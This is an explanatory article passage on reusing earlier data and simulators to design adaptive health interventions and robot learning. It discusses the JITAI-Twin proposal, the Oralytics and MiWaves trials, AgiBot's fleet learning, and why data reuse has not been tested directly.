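Each redesign involves more choices than a team can test on real users. Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, propose maintaining a simulator of the population throughout the life of an app. A just-in-time adaptive intervention is a system, such as HeartSteps, that adapts its support to a person's current situation. They call the simulator a JITAI-Twin. Building or updating one takes five steps:

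1. Draw a diagram of what affects what in the coming deployment, including the actions, the user's situation and the outcomes.
2. Collect the earlier data that best match it.
3. List the mismatches, such as a new sensor or population, and use expert knowledge to fill the gaps.
4. Build and check a basic simulator that reproduces differences between users as well as average behaviour.
5. Create variants in which uncertain assumptions are wrong, and run every candidate algorithm in all of them.

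The team deploys the algorithm that does best by its chosen measure, then updates the simulator with the new data. The simulator variants matter most when the environment has changed. Suppose that design A raises the reward by 5% if people respond as before but lowers it by 10% if suggestions have become half as effective, while design B raises it by 3% and 1% in the same two cases. A simulator fitted only to old data would rank A higher. A team that thinks the second case is more than about 15% likely should choose B.

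The proposal warns against removing people who stopped using an app, since the next deployment will include people like them. Analysts may want to remove them because incomplete records are hard to model. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior*, for example, uses ten participants from the fourth HeartSteps deployment, selected partly because less than 40% of their data were missing. That may be reasonable for studying how behaviour changes within a person, but a simulator built from such data would probably predict too much engagement.

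The main weakness of the approach is that the team can fully test the simulator only with data from the deployment it is supposed to predict, and those data arrive after the team has chosen its algorithm. Until then, the team can check predictions only against earlier data and expert judgement. If it records its predictions before each launch, it can later compare them with the new data. The errors show how much responses changed beyond what the team expected, which is the kind of evidence it needs to set a bias bound for the next deployment.

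Gazi and colleagues base the proposal on experience with three apps, including Oralytics and MiWaves, but they do not compare teams that update a simulator with teams that don't.

### Oralytics

Oralytics sends prompts to people at risk of dental disease and measures their brushing with sensors in an electric toothbrush. After a pilot with 10 people in spring 2023, the main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the trial enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles, each for 70 days, with two decisions a day about whether to send a prompt.

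Oralytics also uses Thompson sampling, but with one model for all participants, updated every week. Before the trial, the team built several simulators from previous studies, and a shared model performed better than separate models in all of them. The survey by Gazi and colleagues lists both Oralytics and MiWaves among the designs that form their initial beliefs from earlier data. About five people joined the Oralytics trial every two weeks, so later participants also benefited from what the algorithm had learned from earlier ones.

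After the trial, the researchers built a new simulator from the records of 72 participants and repeated the comparison 500 times. The average brushing score was 69.7 seconds with the shared model and 69.4 seconds with separate ones. The difference is only 0.5%, but it is about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the simulations. The standard errors don't reflect possible mistakes in the simulator. For the participant at the 25th percentile, the two methods did equally well. Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling was worthwhile, but it made very little difference in this simulation.

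They also used the test that Ghosh and colleagues had developed for HeartSteps. The algorithm learned that an evening prompt helps people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before. It also learned that a morning prompt does not help people who had brushed well, received several prompts and opened the app. In a third situation the algorithm seemed to have learned that prompts work, but the test showed that this was probably due to chance. The team planned to use these results to redesign the algorithm for a second phase, a randomised controlled trial due to start in spring 2025.

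The trial also shows that technical faults can make old data unusable, even if the data aren't outdated. A software fault saved seven participants' records incorrectly, so the analysis covers only 72 participants. The service that ran the algorithm also failed on four days, affecting 23 or 24 people each time.

The team had prepared for such failures. Every morning, the system produced a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days, so a phone that received no update could follow the previous schedule. If the system could not produce a normal schedule, it chose each action with probability 0.5. It stored malformed data but did not learn from them. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that such rules protect participants and keep the data useful for later analysis. Staff also checked daily that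 nobody was receiving too many or too few prompts.

### MiWaves

MiWaves aims to reduce cannabis use among young adults. Its algorithm, reBandit, is a compromise between HeartSteps, which uses a separate model for each user, and Oralytics, which uses one model for all users. It estimates both the effects common to all users and how each user deviates from them. Its decisions for a new user therefore depend mainly on other people's data at first, and increasingly on that user's own.

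The team chose reBandit over simpler algorithms by comparing them in a simulator. The algorithm's reward is the user's engagement with the app, which nobody can measure directly, so the team had to define a substitute measure to use in the simulations. Old data can help choose an algorithm only to the extent that this substitute reflects real engagement. The first study, completed in autumn 2024, tested whether the app was feasible and acceptable to users, not whether the simulations had led the team to the best algorithm.

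### A robot fleet with one shared buffer

Robots can repeat a task far more often than an app can prompt one person, and a failed attempt usually does less harm. AgiBot's *Learning while Deploying* (2026) describes a fleet of two-armed robots that learn a single policy for eight tasks, including restocking groceries, packing shoes and making tea, juice and cocktails. Some tasks take three to five minutes, and a poor grip at the start can cause a failure near the end.

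The policy is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Learning has two stages:

1. Before deployment, the policy trains on a fixed buffer of old data. The buffer contains human demonstrations, records of earlier policies and deliberate exploration of situations that cause failures.
2. During deployment, all the robots send their records to a second, shared buffer. These include successes, failures and runs in which a person stepped in to correct the robot. A central system trains on a mixture of both buffers and regularly sends an updated policy to the whole fleet.

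Many earlier systems kept only the best runs and trained the policy to imitate them. AgiBot's method can also learn from failures because it estimates the value of actions. It predicts a range of possible outcomes for each action instead of a single average, which makes learning more stable when the buffer mixes good and bad runs. For long tasks, it passes information about the final result back several steps at a time. It then adjusts the policy towards actions with higher estimated values.

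AgiBot reports that the method achieved higher success rates than earlier methods for improving a pretrained policy, most clearly on the long tasks. The robots also completed those tasks faster on average. The comparison was between complete training methods, so it does not separate the effect of the old buffer from that of the new data or the learning algorithm.

The case also differs from HeartSteps in what changes. If the robots and tasks stay the same, the old runs remain valid even though they came from other policies, and the main risk is incomplete coverage. A new gripper would make many of the old runs outdated.

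### Has anyone tested reuse itself?

None of these deployments randomly assigned users or robots to start with or without old data. The HeartSteps pilot compared participants with themselves before they had the app. According to its protocol, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the fourth HeartSteps deployment had a single arm, so every participant received the app. The Oralytics comparison of shared and separate models came closest to testing reuse, but it was run in a simulator and concerned data from the same trial.

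Larger trials have tested learning algorithms against other ways of choosing messages. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* analyses 7,711 people in four groups. In the first month, people whose messages a learning algorithm chose averaged 6,282 steps a day, compared with 6,050 to 6,061 in the groups with random messages, fixed messages or neither. In the second month, the lead over the next best group fell from 221 steps to 127. This is good evidence that the algorithm helped, but the comparison cannot show whether older data would have improved or worsened its results.

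The same trial shows why small studies cannot easily answer that question. Daily steps had a standard deviation of about 1,900 between people. With 91 users split into two equal groups, a difference would have to be about 1,100 steps a day for a team to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is five times the learning algorithm's lead in the first month. Detecting a difference of 100 steps would take about 5,800 people per group. Comparing each person's change from an earlier month would require fewer people, but probably still more than a typical HeartSteps trial has.

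The survey by Gazi and colleagues cites two reports that industrial deployments benefited from starting with old data, but most of the evidence it reviews comes from simulated robots. The reports on the health apps show that teams can carry features, priors and simulators from one population to another, and that an algorithm with such a prior can still learn about individual users. They do not show that users did better because of the old data, and they cannot rule out negative transfer.

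HeartSteps would suit a direct test because each user has a separate algorithm. The team could give half the users the prior from earlier data and the other half a much wider one, without either group's data affecting the other's decisions. The comparison should focus on the first few weeks, when the prior has the most influence. In Oralytics, the team would have to train two shared models, each on its own group of participants.

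The HeartSteps team could also run an easier test with the data it already has. It could build a simulator from the 91 users with hypertension and run the algorithm in it twice, once with the prior from the first trial and once with a wide prior. The result would depend on the simulator's accuracy, but the simulated users would at least be modelled on the new population. The app randomised its suggestions to these users throughout the trial, so the team can estimate their responses without relying on the first trial's results.
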